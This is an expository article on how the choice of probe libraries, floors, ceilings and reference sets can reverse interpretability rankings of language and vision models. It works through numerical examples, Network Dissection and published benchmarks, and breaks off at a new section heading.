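# How the choice of probes and scaling constants changes interpretability rankings, and how to test for it

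## Probes, scaling constants and rankings

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained neural network: what information its internal states hold, which parts of it produce a given behaviour, and whether a person can describe any of this in words. Much of this work produces a single score. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, on a network's internal states and measure how well each probe predicts some property of the input. They then rescale the results against reference values and average them. They use the average to compare, for example, two language models or two layers of one model.

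Researchers have to choose probes and reference values. Usually several choices are about equally easy to defend, and some of them rank the compared systems differently. This matters because teams use the ranking to decide which model to study further, which layer to monitor and which tool to adopt. The ranking should also be more robust than the absolute scores. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method in language research, concludes that absolute claims about the quality of a representation are hard to make, but that relative claims are possible with good controls.

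### From activations to a probe score

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers from the layer before it and computes a new list. For a given input, these numbers are the layer's activations. In a language model, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own list at every layer, typically thousands of numbers long. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) distinguish activations from representations in *Position*. They define a representation as $h^{(l)} = \phi^{(l)}(a^{(l)})$, where $a^{(l)}$ is the activations at layer $l$ and $\phi^{(l)}$ is a map, which may be learned, that re-expresses them in coordinates that may show their structure better. When $\phi^{(l)}$ changes nothing, the representation is the same as the activations. Belinkov, like many authors, calls the activations themselves representations.

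The linear probe got its name from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who worked on image networks and compared probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. For a concrete recipe, take Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and one of their tasks: deciding whether a newspaper headline ran on the front page. They run Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, on every headline and save the layer-20 activations at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. Each saved vector $h$ gets a label, 1 for front page and 0 otherwise. Logistic regression then finds one weight per coordinate, plus an offset, so that

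$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes out close to 1 for the front-page headlines and close to 0 for the rest. Only $w$ and $b$ change during this fitting. The language model stays frozen.

The last step is to test the probe on headlines that weren't used to fit it. This is necessary because Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 examples, fewer than the number of coordinates in the activations, so a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. They report the held-out AUC, which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly drawn positive example a higher probability than a randomly drawn negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

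### Readable is not the same as used

A good held-out score shows that a classifier of this kind can read the property out of these activations. Probe scores tend to rise with depth, even though no layer of a network can hold more information about the input than the input itself does. Alain and Bengio explain this by comparing a picture of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of its file. The dump contains all the information, but nobody could spot the lion from it quickly enough to escape. A probe measures how easily a particular kind of classifier can use the information. A low score is therefore also specific to the kind of classifier, since a linear probe can miss a property that a more flexible one would find.

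A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Researchers train the probe separately, after the model is trained, and the procedure doesn't affect the model's output. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, a probe that predicts whether a model will refuse a request justifies the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not the claim that the layer computes refusal. Getting closer to the second claim requires intervening on the model. Belinkov describes an experiment by Elazar and colleagues, who removed grammatical properties from a language model's representations by repeatedly training linear probes and projecting out the directions they found. High probe scores did not reliably correspond to large losses in the model's performance after the removal.

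Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found a gap between decodability and causal use in a setting where the right answer is known. They trained tiny transformers (two layers, one attention head) to continue strings of nested brackets. A probe could recover the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth, but removing the depth directions did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the single attention link from a closing bracket to the opener it must match lowered accuracy by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. However, further interventions showed that the depth and distance directions help compute where attention goes, so it is safer to describe them as "not necessary" than as "not used".

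*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. It took a probe for truth and broke the model's activations down with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites activations as a sparse sum of learned directions, called latents. Some latents mattered both to the probe and, by a gradient estimate, to the model's own True/False answer. Removing these flipped up to 27% of answers. Removing latents that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The gap between the first two groups is narrower on a held-out split, at 12.2% against 8.5%, so I would not rely on the size of the original gap.

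A probe can fail to show a ranking that an intervention reveals. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an example in *Chameleon-7B*, a model trained on text and images. A probe on all 4,096 coordinates separates the tasks at every layer, so all layers tie, while intervening along one direction has its largest effect at layer 5. A probe restricted to that direction narrows the search, but only to layers 0 to 15.

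Published wording often blurs the distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They present this count as a pilot, and it depends on how causally one reads verbs like "encodes". Probe scores rank how readable information is, and separate evidence is needed to show that the same ranking holds for how much the model uses it.

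### What a probe library contains

Each probe covers one property, so comparisons normally use many probes. The whole set behind a score is called a probe library, and it consists of the target properties, the datasets that supply labelled examples of them, and the kinds of classifier used to detect them. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets with yes/no labels, on subjects as varied as logical entailment, the sport an athlete plays and the emotion in a tweet. Their five kinds of baseline classifier were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks.

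Belinkov writes the result of a probing experiment as $\text{PERF}(g, f, D_O, D_P)$, where $g$ is the probe, $f$ is the model, $D_O$ is the model's training data and $D_P$ is the probing dataset. The score depends on the probe and both datasets as well as the model, though it is usually quoted as a fact about the model.

A probe library leaves room for choice in its properties, datasets and classifiers. Researchers have to choose the properties in advance, and in practice they choose ones that already have annotated data, often only in English. The size and composition of probing datasets had received little study when Belinkov wrote. He cites work in which more complex classifiers scored consistently higher but ranked the representations in the same order. He also notes that the ranking can reverse under a different measure, such as selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real task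 minus its accuracy on a control task with random labels. Selectivity subtracts the control accuracy because a probe can do well by memorising which label goes with each word, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes.

### The general score

Suppose a probe reaches 87.8% accuracy. Belinkov uses this figure to ask whether that is high or low, and there's no answer without something to compare it with. Most published scores supply the comparison in some version of this formula:

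$$S(m) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \frac{r_i(m) - f_i}{c_i - f_i}$$

- $S(m)$ is the overall score of system $m$, and $n$ is the number of probes.
- $r_i(m)$ is the raw score of system $m$ on probe $i$, such as an accuracy or an AUC.
- $f_i$ is the floor, the score attainable without the thing being measured, for example from simple features of the input text.
- $c_i$ is the ceiling, the best score attainable from all the available information.
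- $c_i - f_i$ is the headroom, the range in which a system can show anything.
- $w_i$ is the weight of probe $i$. With all weights equal to $1/n$ the score is a plain average.

Normalisation constants are the reference values, such as floors and ceilings, that shift or divide a raw score. A system at a probe's floor gets 0 on that probe, and a system at its ceiling gets 1. The formula also works for losses, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both become negative and the fraction still runs from 0 to 1. A score that uses raw accuracies also has constants, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1 for every probe.

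The fraction for a single probe comes from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026), which applies it to a transformer trained to pool the results of several studies of the same effect. The probe's target is a measure of the studies' combined precision, and the raw score is $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts. The floor is the $R^2$ from the studies' reported sampling variances alone, and the ceiling is the $R^2$ from the variances and reported effects together. On data like the training data, the raw score is 0.64, the floor 0.01 and the ceiling 0.82, so the model recovers $0.63/0.81$, or 78%, of the headroom. On data where sampling noise dominates, the raw score drops to 0.40, but the floor is 0.09 and the ceiling 0.47, so the model recovers $0.31/0.38$, or 82%. The representation looks much worse by raw score, but it held up as a share of headroom because the score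 fell along with how informative the data were.

Garg could compute these constants exactly because he knew how the data arose. For most models, researchers have to estimate them, and they disagree about what to estimate. Belinkov lists several floors in use, including always guessing the most common label, probing simple word vectors, and probing a copy of the network with random weights. For ceilings, researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or a model trained specially for the task. In Alain and Bengio's network for recognising handwritten digits, for example, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers before any training. If the ceiling is perfect accuracy, a one-point gain is an eighth of the scale with a floor at 8% error and half of it with a floor at 2%. Changing a constant can therefore reverse a ranking when scores from several probes are added together.

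### What gets ranked

The letter $m$ in the formula can stand for a whole model, for a layer or representation inside one, or for an interpretability tool.

Comparisons between whole models are the least controlled, because the models tend to differ in training data as well as design. Belinkov warns that a difference in probe scores then supports a conclusion about those particular trained models, not their architectures. A floor made by randomising the network's weights will also differ from model to model, so $f_i$ in the formula becomes $f_i(m)$.

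Layers of one model share training data and input, so a floor computed from the input is the same for all of them. Alain and Bengio ranked the layers of ResNet-50, an image classifier, by probe error on the image categories. The error fell from 0.94 after the first block to 0.31 after the last, rising only once, from 0.76 to 0.77.

When interpretability tools are ranked, the model stays fixed and the method for reading it varies. *SAEBench* (2025) scores sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on a suite that includes probing with a few latents, automated interpretability scoring and unlearning. Kantamneni and colleagues asked a narrower question, whether probes built on SAE latents help a researcher who already has ordinary probes. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and reported its test score, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. Under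 standard conditions, they selected SAE probes on 14 of 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average test performance. SAE probes also gave no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were noisy. This kind of ranking is directly relevant to which tools people use, but it covers only one of the jobs SAEs might do.

### Which alternatives count

Measuring something different can easily reverse a ranking. If model A beats model B on grammar probes but loses on geography probes, the reversal doesn't indicate a flaw in the method. A reversal is troubling only when it comes from a choice that should not affect the answer, such as switching to an admissible alternative. An admissible alternative is another probe or scaling constant that one can defend as answering the same question equally well.

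The distinction comes from psychology, where researchers have for some years used multiverse analysis, rerunning one analysis under many combinations of choices. In *Multicurious*, Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026) separate defensible choices from equivalent ones. Their example is a task scored either by the proportion of correct responses or by $d'$, which corrects for a participant's bias towards one response. Both scores are common and would pass peer review, but the first measures overall accuracy and the second measures sensitivity, so a disagreement between them is not evidence about the robustness of either.

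Changes to a probe can also be divided into those that should not affect a ranking and those that change the question. Drawing a new random split of the data, or replacing a dataset with another of equal quality for the same property and kind of text, should not change which system ranks higher. Changing the floor does change the question. In the digit example, using the network's input as the floor tests what the network adds to the raw image, while using the untrained network tests what training adds. Both questions are good ones, and the ranking may legitimately differ between them. Changing the classifier can be either kind of change. Replacing a linear probe with a deep one changes the question for somebody who wants to know how easily a property can be extracted, but the deep probe may be the better instrument for somebody who wants to know whether the information is there at all.

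If the set of options is too wide, a summary over all combinations mostly describes analyses with at least one inferior choice. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, point out that if an analysis has five two-way choices, and one option is better in each, only 1 in 32 combinations (about 3%) is fully justified. With three options per choice, the share is 0.4%. Short and colleagues do allow the wider set, but only to find out why published results disagree.

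The opposite abuse, which is at least as tempting, is to dismiss an unwelcome reversal by claiming that the alternative answered a different question. The best protection is to fix the question first. Garg's rule is to choose the floor and ceiling from the scientific question, independently of the probe scores, and to report a series of nested floors where the question does not single one out. Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend sorting choices into equivalent, non-equivalent and uncertain before the analysis, and treating any analysis over the uncertain ones as exploratory. Many choices in probing probably belong in the uncertain group for now, since few people have checked which probes and constants are interchangeable.

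## How a small change reverses a ranking, in numbers

Some changes of constants can never reverse a ranking. Take a single probe whose floor $f$ and ceiling $c$ are the same for both systems. The gap between the two scores is

$$S(A) - S(B) = \frac{r(A) - f}{c - f} - \frac{r(B) - f}{c - f} = \frac{r(A) - r(B)}{c - f}$$

The floor cancels in the numerator and the headroom $c - f$ is positive, so the system with the higher raw score stays ahead whatever floor and ceiling the researchers pick, as long as they use the same pair for both systems. The constants only change the size of the lead. If the researchers also set every score below the floor to zero, two systems below it will tie, but their order still can't reverse.

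### Over several probes, constants act as weights

With more than one probe, write $d_i$ for A's raw lead on probe $i$ (negative where B leads) and $h_i$ for the headroom $c_i - f_i$. Then

$$S(A) - S(B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{w_i}{h_i} \, d_i$$

Each floor still cancels, so it affects the comparison only through the headroom. A's lead on each probe is multiplied by $w_i/h_i$, so halving a probe's headroom has the same effect as doubling its weight. Multiplying every headroom by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, because the relative weights stay the same.

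Suppose A scores 0.80 on probe 1 and 0.60 on probe 2, while B scores 0.70 and 0.68. Both probes have a floor of 0.50, a ceiling of 1.00 and equal weight. A leads with an average rescaled score of 0.40 to B's 0.38. The table shows the result of several changes, each made separately to this starting point.

| Change | A | B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.400 | 0.380 | A |
| Raw scores (floors 0, ceilings 1) | 0.700 | 0.690 | A |
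| Ceiling of probe 2 at 0.85 | 0.443 | 0.457 | B |
| Floor of probe 2 at 0.62 | 0.274 | 0.279 | B |
| Floor of probe 2 at 0.62, scores below it set to 0 | 0.300 | 0.279 | A |
| Probe 3 added: A 0.70, B 0.73, same floor and ceiling | 0.400 | 0.407 | B |

A leads by 0.10 on probe 1 and trails by 0.08 on probe 2, so with equal weights A stays ahead only while $h_2/h_1$ is above 0.8. With $h_1$ at 0.50, $h_2$ must be above 0.40, so any ceiling below 0.90 on probe 2 puts B ahead. A researcher who takes human performance as the ceiling, instead of perfect accuracy, could easily arrive at 0.85.

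Raising the floor to 0.62 puts B in the lead, as lowering the ceiling does, but only if negative scores are kept. A falls below that floor on probe 2, and clipping its negative score to zero puts A back in the lead, so the choice to clip can also decide the ranking. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using the same floor-and-ceiling formula to compare versions of a model across benchmarks, without clipping values outside the range from 0 to 1.

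More generally, if A scores at least as high as B on every probe, and higher on one, no choice of shared constants or positive weights can put B ahead. If each system leads somewhere, some set of headrooms will always reverse the order, and what matters is whether that set is defensible. Suppose researchers can agree on a range for each headroom, from $h_i^{\min}$ to $h_i^{\max}$. The worst case for A has large headrooms where A leads and small ones where B leads, so A's lead is safe over the whole range if

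$$\sum_{i:\, d_i > 0} \frac{w_i \, d_i}{h_i^{\max}} \; > \; \sum_{i:\, d_i < 0} \frac{w_i \, |d_i|}{h_i^{\min}}$$

In the example, A keeps its lead if the two headrooms are wrong in opposite directions by up to 11% each, but can lose it beyond that. The test is somewhat strict because it lets each headroom vary independently. A mistake that affects all the floors tends to move the headrooms together, so in that case the order is safer than the test suggests.

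Probes with little headroom cause the most trouble because they can have the greatest influence on the average. A one-point raw lead on a probe with a headroom of 0.05 contributes as much as a ten-point lead on a probe with a headroom of 0.50. A one-point error in the first probe's ceiling also changes its weight by about a fifth.

Decision analysts, who score options on several attributes, have a rule for this. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, multiplies an attribute's weight by $r/R$ when the range of its scale changes from $R$ to $r$. When the ceiling of probe 2 drops from 1.00 to 0.85, its headroom drops from 0.50 to 0.35, so its weight should also drop from 0.50 to 0.35. This restores the original result of 0.40 to 0.38 exactly. A plain average does not make this correction, and people who set weights by judgement make too little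 of it. Two of the studies that Monat reviews found averages of 0.34 on an index where 0 is no correction and 1 is the full correction.

In Monat's example, a car buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the buyer rescales each attribute so that the best car gets 10 and the worst gets 0, the $200 difference in price spans the whole scale, and the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7.0 points. The Accord costs the most but is best on everything else. Monat's full correction lowers the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord then beats the Cavalier by about 8.2 to 1.8.

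The correction is not always right. If a researcher lowers a probe's ceiling because nobody could score above 0.85 on it, the extra weight may be intended, since closing eight points of a small gap is arguably a greater achievement than closing eight points of a large one. But the researcher should then defend that choice as a weighting.

### Adding a probe

Adding a probe can reverse the ranking even if the old probes' constants stay the same. In the example, A's net advantage before averaging is $0.10/0.50 - 0.08/0.50 = 0.04$. If the third probe also has a headroom of 0.50, B overtakes A when it leads on that probe by more than $0.04 \times 0.50 = 0.02$. In the table, B leads by three points on probe 3, which is enough to rank it first even though A leads by ten points on probe 1.

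Adding a probe can reverse the ranking even when it measures a property that is already covered. Suppose we add a second dataset for the property behind probe 2, and both systems get the same scores on it as they did on probe 2. B then leads by 0.373 to 0.333, because that property now has two thirds of the weight instead of half. Averaging all the probes in a library equally therefore gives more weight to subjects with more datasets, even if the library's designers didn't mean to rank those subjects as more important.

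### Constants that differ between systems

The ranking from a single probe can also reverse if each system has its own scaling constants. Suppose system A scores 0.64 and system B scores 0.60, and both have a floor of zero. If A's ceiling is 0.82 and B's is 0.75, then A reaches $0.64/0.82 = 0.78$ of its ceiling and B reaches $0.60/0.75 = 0.80$. A's raw score is about 7% higher than B's, but its ceiling is about 9% higher, so dividing by the ceiling puts B ahead.

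Separate ceilings make sense when the systems receive different information. If A reads a whole document and B reads only its first page, B may make better use of what it gets. But researchers usually estimate a ceiling by training predictors on the full input, and Garg notes that such estimates tend to be too low, which inflates the normalised score. If B's true ceiling were also 0.82, its share would be 0.73 and A would lead. B comes out ahead whenever its estimated ceiling is below about 0.77, so an underestimate of just over 0.05 would reverse the ranking.

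Using a separate floor for each network can also reverse a ranking. Suppose A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.78, and their floors are the scores of their untrained copies, 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B. With a ceiling of 1.00, A has covered 33% of the distance from its floor to the ceiling and B has covered 45%. Training added more to B, although the property is still easier to read from A.

*One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (Nematallah, 2026) describes a similar problem in computer benchmarking. Some studies of cache replacement policies, the rules for deciding what data a processor keeps in its fast memory, divide each policy's speed on several cores by its speed on one core. If one policy runs at 10 on one core and 30 on four, and another runs at 8 and 28, the faster policy scores 3.0 and the slower one scores 3.5. The faster policy scores lower because it has less room to improve before it reaches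 a hardware bottleneck. The ratio is a sensible way to measure how well speed scales with more cores, but it shouldn't be used to rank policies by speed.

### Constants taken from the systems compared

Many benchmarks calculate their scaling constants from the scores of the systems they compare. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science on tables, gives the best model in each setting a 1 and the worst a 0, and places the rest between them. If A and B were the only systems compared, they would tie at 0.5 under this rule, because each is best on one probe and worst on the other.

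Adding a third system, C, can then determine which of the two ranks higher. If C scores 0.50 on probe 1 and 0.65 on probe 2, the range on probe 1 grows to 0.30, which shrinks A's normalized lead there, and B wins by 0.83 to 0.50. If C scores 0.75 and 0.40 instead, the range on probe 2 grows to 0.28, and A wins by 0.86 to 0.50. Neither A nor B has changed, and C doesn't have to be a serious contender.

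A published interpretability score has the same property. Margot and Luta (2020), in *A New Method to Compare the Interpretability of Rule-based Algorithms*, compare algorithms whose output is a list of if-then rules, or a decision tree that one can rewrite as such a list. These models are readable without probes, but the arithmetic of the score is much the same:

$$I(A) = \alpha_1 P(A) + \alpha_2 Q(A) + \alpha_3 \frac{L_{\min}}{L(A)}$$

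- $P(A)$ is predictivity: 1 minus the model's error divided by the error of a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average.
- $Q(A)$ is stability: the overlap between the rule sets that the algorithm produces from two independent samples of data.
- $L(A)$ is the total length of the model's rules, meaning the number of conditions summed over all of them, and $L_{\min}$ is the smallest such total in the set of algorithms compared. Their ratio is the simplicity term.
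- The weights $\alpha$ add up to 1, and Margot and Luta set each to a third in their applications.

Adding a third algorithm can reverse the ranking of two others. This example leaves out stability and puts half the weight on each of the other two terms. Algorithm A has a predictivity of 0.80 and a total length of 20, and algorithm B has a predictivity of 0.70 and a total length of 10. With only these two in the set, $L_{\min}$ is 10, so A's simplicity is 0.5 and B's is 1. B ranks above A, with a score of 0.85 to 0.65. Adding algorithm C, which has a single rule of length 1, lowers A's simplicity to 0.05 and B's to 0.10. A now ranks above B, by 0.425 to 0.40. B is still half as long as A, but the simplicity gap has shrunk from 0.5 to 0.05, while the predictivity gap is still 0.10. The reversal doesn't depend on how well C predicts.

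Margot and Luta's own results contain a similar case. On a dataset about computer hardware, NodeHarvest scores 0.56 and a regression tree 0.52. Their simplicity scores depend heavily on a third method, the Covering Algorithm, which produces very short rule sets. Without it, SIRUS would be the simplest method, and the other simplicity scores would rise about fourfold. The regression tree would then lead NodeHarvest by roughly 0.66 to 0.60. These recalculated figures are approximate because they are based on averages over ten test splits, but the regression tree overtakes NodeHarvest once the simplicity scores rise by a factor of about 2.2. SIRUS ranks first on this dataset with or without the Covering Algorithm.

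Margot and Luta say that the score "only makes sense within this set of algorithms" and for the given setting, but later users of such scores can still run into this limitation. In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) add a term to the formula for the number of conditions per rule, and also define an understandability score that leaves out predictivity. They rescale rule counts and conditions per rule between the lowest and highest values. Their own method and an older one, RuleFit, get understandability scores of about 0.90 to 0.94 on regression tasks, against 0.63 to 0.74 on classification. They attribute the difference to Random Forest, which does much worse on regression and so widens the gap to the other methods. The higher scores therefore do not mean that the rules themselves are easier to understand on regression tasks.

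Researchers have long disputed whether such effects are a fault. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces the dispute to Belton and Gear, who showed that adding an inferior or nearly identical option could reorder the original ones in the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method for ranking options on several criteria. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option may legitimately change the context of a decision. That is plausible for a buyer who learns about the market from a new offer, but much less plausible for a measurement. Adding C doesn't change what a probe can read from A or the length of A's rules, so it shouldn't change which of A and B is more interpretable.

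The remedy is to set the constants independently of the systems being compared. Each system's score then depends only on its own results, so adding a system cannot reorder the others. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, likewise traces rank reversals in a supplier-selection example to normalisation that changes with the set being compared. Margot and Luta suggest surveying people about the largest rule set they would accept and using its length as a fixed reference in place of $L_{\min}$. Adding C would then no longer affect the ranking of A and B, but the reference length would still act as a weight. In the example with A, B and C, A wins if the reference length is below 2, and B wins if it is above 2.

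Scaling constants that are meant to be fixed also tend to change. *Beam Model Technical Report* raised the upper references as stronger models appeared. It held the references constant within each aggregate and warns that aggregates are directly comparable only with the same reference set. Changing the references can alter the ranking as well as the scores. Raising the reference on probe 2 from 0.85 to 1.00 puts A back ahead of B.

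### Other ways of averaging

*How not to lie with statistics* (1986) recommends avoiding this problem by averaging normalised benchmark results with the geometric mean (the $n$-th root of the product of the $n$ scores) instead of the arithmetic mean. Nematallah explains that with the geometric mean, dividing every system's result by the same baseline divides every system's average by the same number, so the choice of baseline can't affect the ranking.

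With the geometric mean, the choice of shared ceilings can't change the ranking, but the choice of floors can, because researchers subtract floors from the scores. With floors of zero, A leads with a geometric mean of $\sqrt{0.80 \times 0.60} = 0.693$ to B's $\sqrt{0.70 \times 0.68} = 0.690$. With floors of 0.50, the products are $0.30 \times 0.10 = 0.030$ for A and $0.20 \times 0.18 = 0.036$ for B, so B leads. A system at the floor on one probe gets an overall score of zero, however well it does on the others. The geometric mean also treats equal percentage gains as equal, so going from 0.2 to 0.4 of the headroom counts as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. It is a reasonable choice for someone who wants that, but it measures something somewhat different from the arithmetic mean.

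Another option is to ignore the sizes of the gaps between scores and average each system's ranks. *What are the best systems?* (2022) tested this on synthetic scores. Doubling the scores of one task produced an error of more than 90% in the ranking by means and had no effect on the ranking by ranks. With average ranks, however, a third system can again affect how A and B compare. A and B tie on average rank, with one first place each, but adding any C that falls between them on one probe and below both on the other breaks the tie.

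In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found that adding one model to a ranking can reverse the order of two others. They used HELM MMLU, a public set of results for 23 older language models on 57 exam subjects. For one history exam, they ranked fifteen models by accuracy, response time and answer length, then averaged the ranks. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. They then added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all fifteen but faster than Claude-3-Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. This moved Claude-3-Opus down one place on response time but left GPT-3.5's place unchanged. In the new overall ranking, GPT-3.5 was fourth and Claude-3-Opus fifth. The researchers found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

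Adding a new model can't change the result of a majority vote among the metrics between two existing models, because the vote compares two models at a time, but the results can form a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4. A search over sets of three metrics found cycles in 51 subjects. Arrow's theorem, a result from voting theory, rules out a general fix. With three or more models, no rule can turn every possible combination of rankings into a consistent overall order while also respecting unanimous preferences, preventing any single metric from dictating the result, and making the order of two models depend only on how the metrics rank those two.

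Gordienko and colleagues look for cases where the rankings have enough structure that the theorem doesn't apply. For example, it may be possible to arrange the models along a line so that each metric has a single peak and ranks models lower the further they are from it. They found such an arrangement in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, or about 41%. The theorem also doesn't apply to a weighted sum with fixed constants, because the sum uses the sizes of the gaps between models as well as their order. Researchers who use one have to decide how much a gap on one probe counts relative to a gap on another, and they do this, knowingly or not, when they set the floors and ceilings.

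## Counting interpretable units in vision models

Computer vision researchers have ranked whole networks by how many of their units respond to something a person can name. A unit here is one filter of a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s. The network applies each filter at every position of an image, so each unit produces a grid of activations called an activation map.

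### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, score a layer of a network in five steps:

1. They assemble a library of images with labelled visual concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. The library, Broden, merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours.
2. They run the network on every image and find, for each unit $k$, the threshold $T_k$ that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
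3. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and mark the region $M_k(x)$ where it exceeds $T_k$.
4. They compare this region with the region $L_c(x)$ that carries the label for concept $c$. The measure is intersection over union, summed over all images $x$ with labels of the same category:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

5. If a unit's best overlap with any concept is above 0.04, they count it as a detector for that concept. The score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

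The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. Combined with the 0.5% threshold, however, it can exclude common colours. Broden labels every pixel with one of eleven colours. If a colour covers a share $p$ of all pixels, even a unit that responds only to that colour has an overlap of at most $0.005/p$, so no unit can reach the cut-off for a colour that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. If the threshold let through 1% of positions, the limit would be 25%.

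Bau and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer of four network designs and found ResNet the most interpretable, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to recognise scenes, on the Places dataset, scored higher than networks trained to recognise objects, on ImageNet. Bau and colleagues say that changing the overlap cut-off changes the number of detectors but that "relative orderings remain stable". They don't give the counts behind this statement, and it doesn't cover the activation threshold.

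The score also depends on which directions in activation space count as units. When Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. The rotation preserves the layer's information, so a linear probe on all the coordinates could do equally well before and after. Network Dissection's rankings therefore reflect how well single units line up with concepts, rather than how easily a probe can read the concepts out.

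### Counts and shares

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) added a fifth architecture, DenseNet, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the work. DenseNet came second to ResNet. They also divided each network's count by the number of units in the layer, which put VGG first. They prefer the plain count because it better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts.

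The number of units is a normalisation constant that differs between systems. Bau and colleagues' check against human judgement contains the figures for a similar reversal between layers. It used the units of a scene-trained AlexNet for which raters agreed with a written description:

| Layer | Interpretable units | All units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 96 | 59% |
| 2 | 126 | 256 | 49% |
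| 3 | 247 | 384 | 64% |
| 4 | 258 | 384 | 67% |
| 5 | 194 | 256 | 76% |

Layer 4 has the most interpretable units, but layer 5 has the largest share. Layers 1 and 2 also change places.

Layer width affects both the number of unique detectors and their share of the layer's units. Each unit gets at most one label, so a layer with 256 units can't have more than 256 unique detectors. Zhou and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and found many more unique detectors, with almost the same classification accuracy. Widening it further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the count, so the share must fall by roughly 60% between 768 and 2,048 units, even though the network has lost no concepts. The count is useful for finding out how many concepts have a detector somewhere in the layer, but someone who has to inspect every unit and wants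 the most concepts for the effort is better served by the share.

The content of the library also affects the ranking. Zhou and colleagues trained one AlexNet without dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. It had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the ordinary version, so it would rank higher with a library of textures and lower with a library of objects. Broden has 584 object classes and 47 textures, so an unweighted count leaves far more room for differences in objects. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit matching a concept missing from Broden will score badly. This seems to have affected the early layers. In layer 1, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the labels people had written. In layer 5 the figures were 71% and 91%.

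### Swapping the labelled images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the result depends on the images. They ran Network Dissection on a ResNet18 trained to classify scenes, once with ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images), both parts of Broden. In the network's second-to-last layer, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both datasets. About half of these got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

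Both labels could be right, because some units respond to several things. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this and found that only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both of their concepts. However, many of the failing overlaps are recorded as exactly zero, which would also happen if a dataset had few or no labels for the concept. I therefore think units that respond to several things could explain more of the disagreement than this check suggests.

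The swap changes the count as well as the labels. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' list of the 123 units, the ADE20k labels cover about 57 different concepts and the Pascal labels cover 45, so the same units of the same network lose about a fifth of their unique detectors. The list omits units that passed with only one dataset, so these counts are not full Network Dissection scores. The experiment also used only one network, so it doesn't show a rank reversal, which would require the swap to affect some networks' counts more than others'. But a fifth is large compared with the lead one network might have over another, so researchers should recheck a ranking with a second dataset before relying on it.

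Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training images. To measure the resemblance, they retrained the model's final layer to reproduce its original predictions on each probe dataset. This reached 75.7% accuracy on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which they treat as an upper bound on how much of the model an explanation from that dataset can capture. The advice makes sense for explaining one model, but it is hard to apply when comparing models with different training data. Following it strictly would mean using different probe datasets for a scene network and an object network, so their scores would no longer be comparable. With a shared probe dataset, the upper bound may be higher for one network than for the other. This might explain some of the lead Places networks have over ImageNet networks, since Broden contains 468 scene classes.

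### The Machine Interpretability Score

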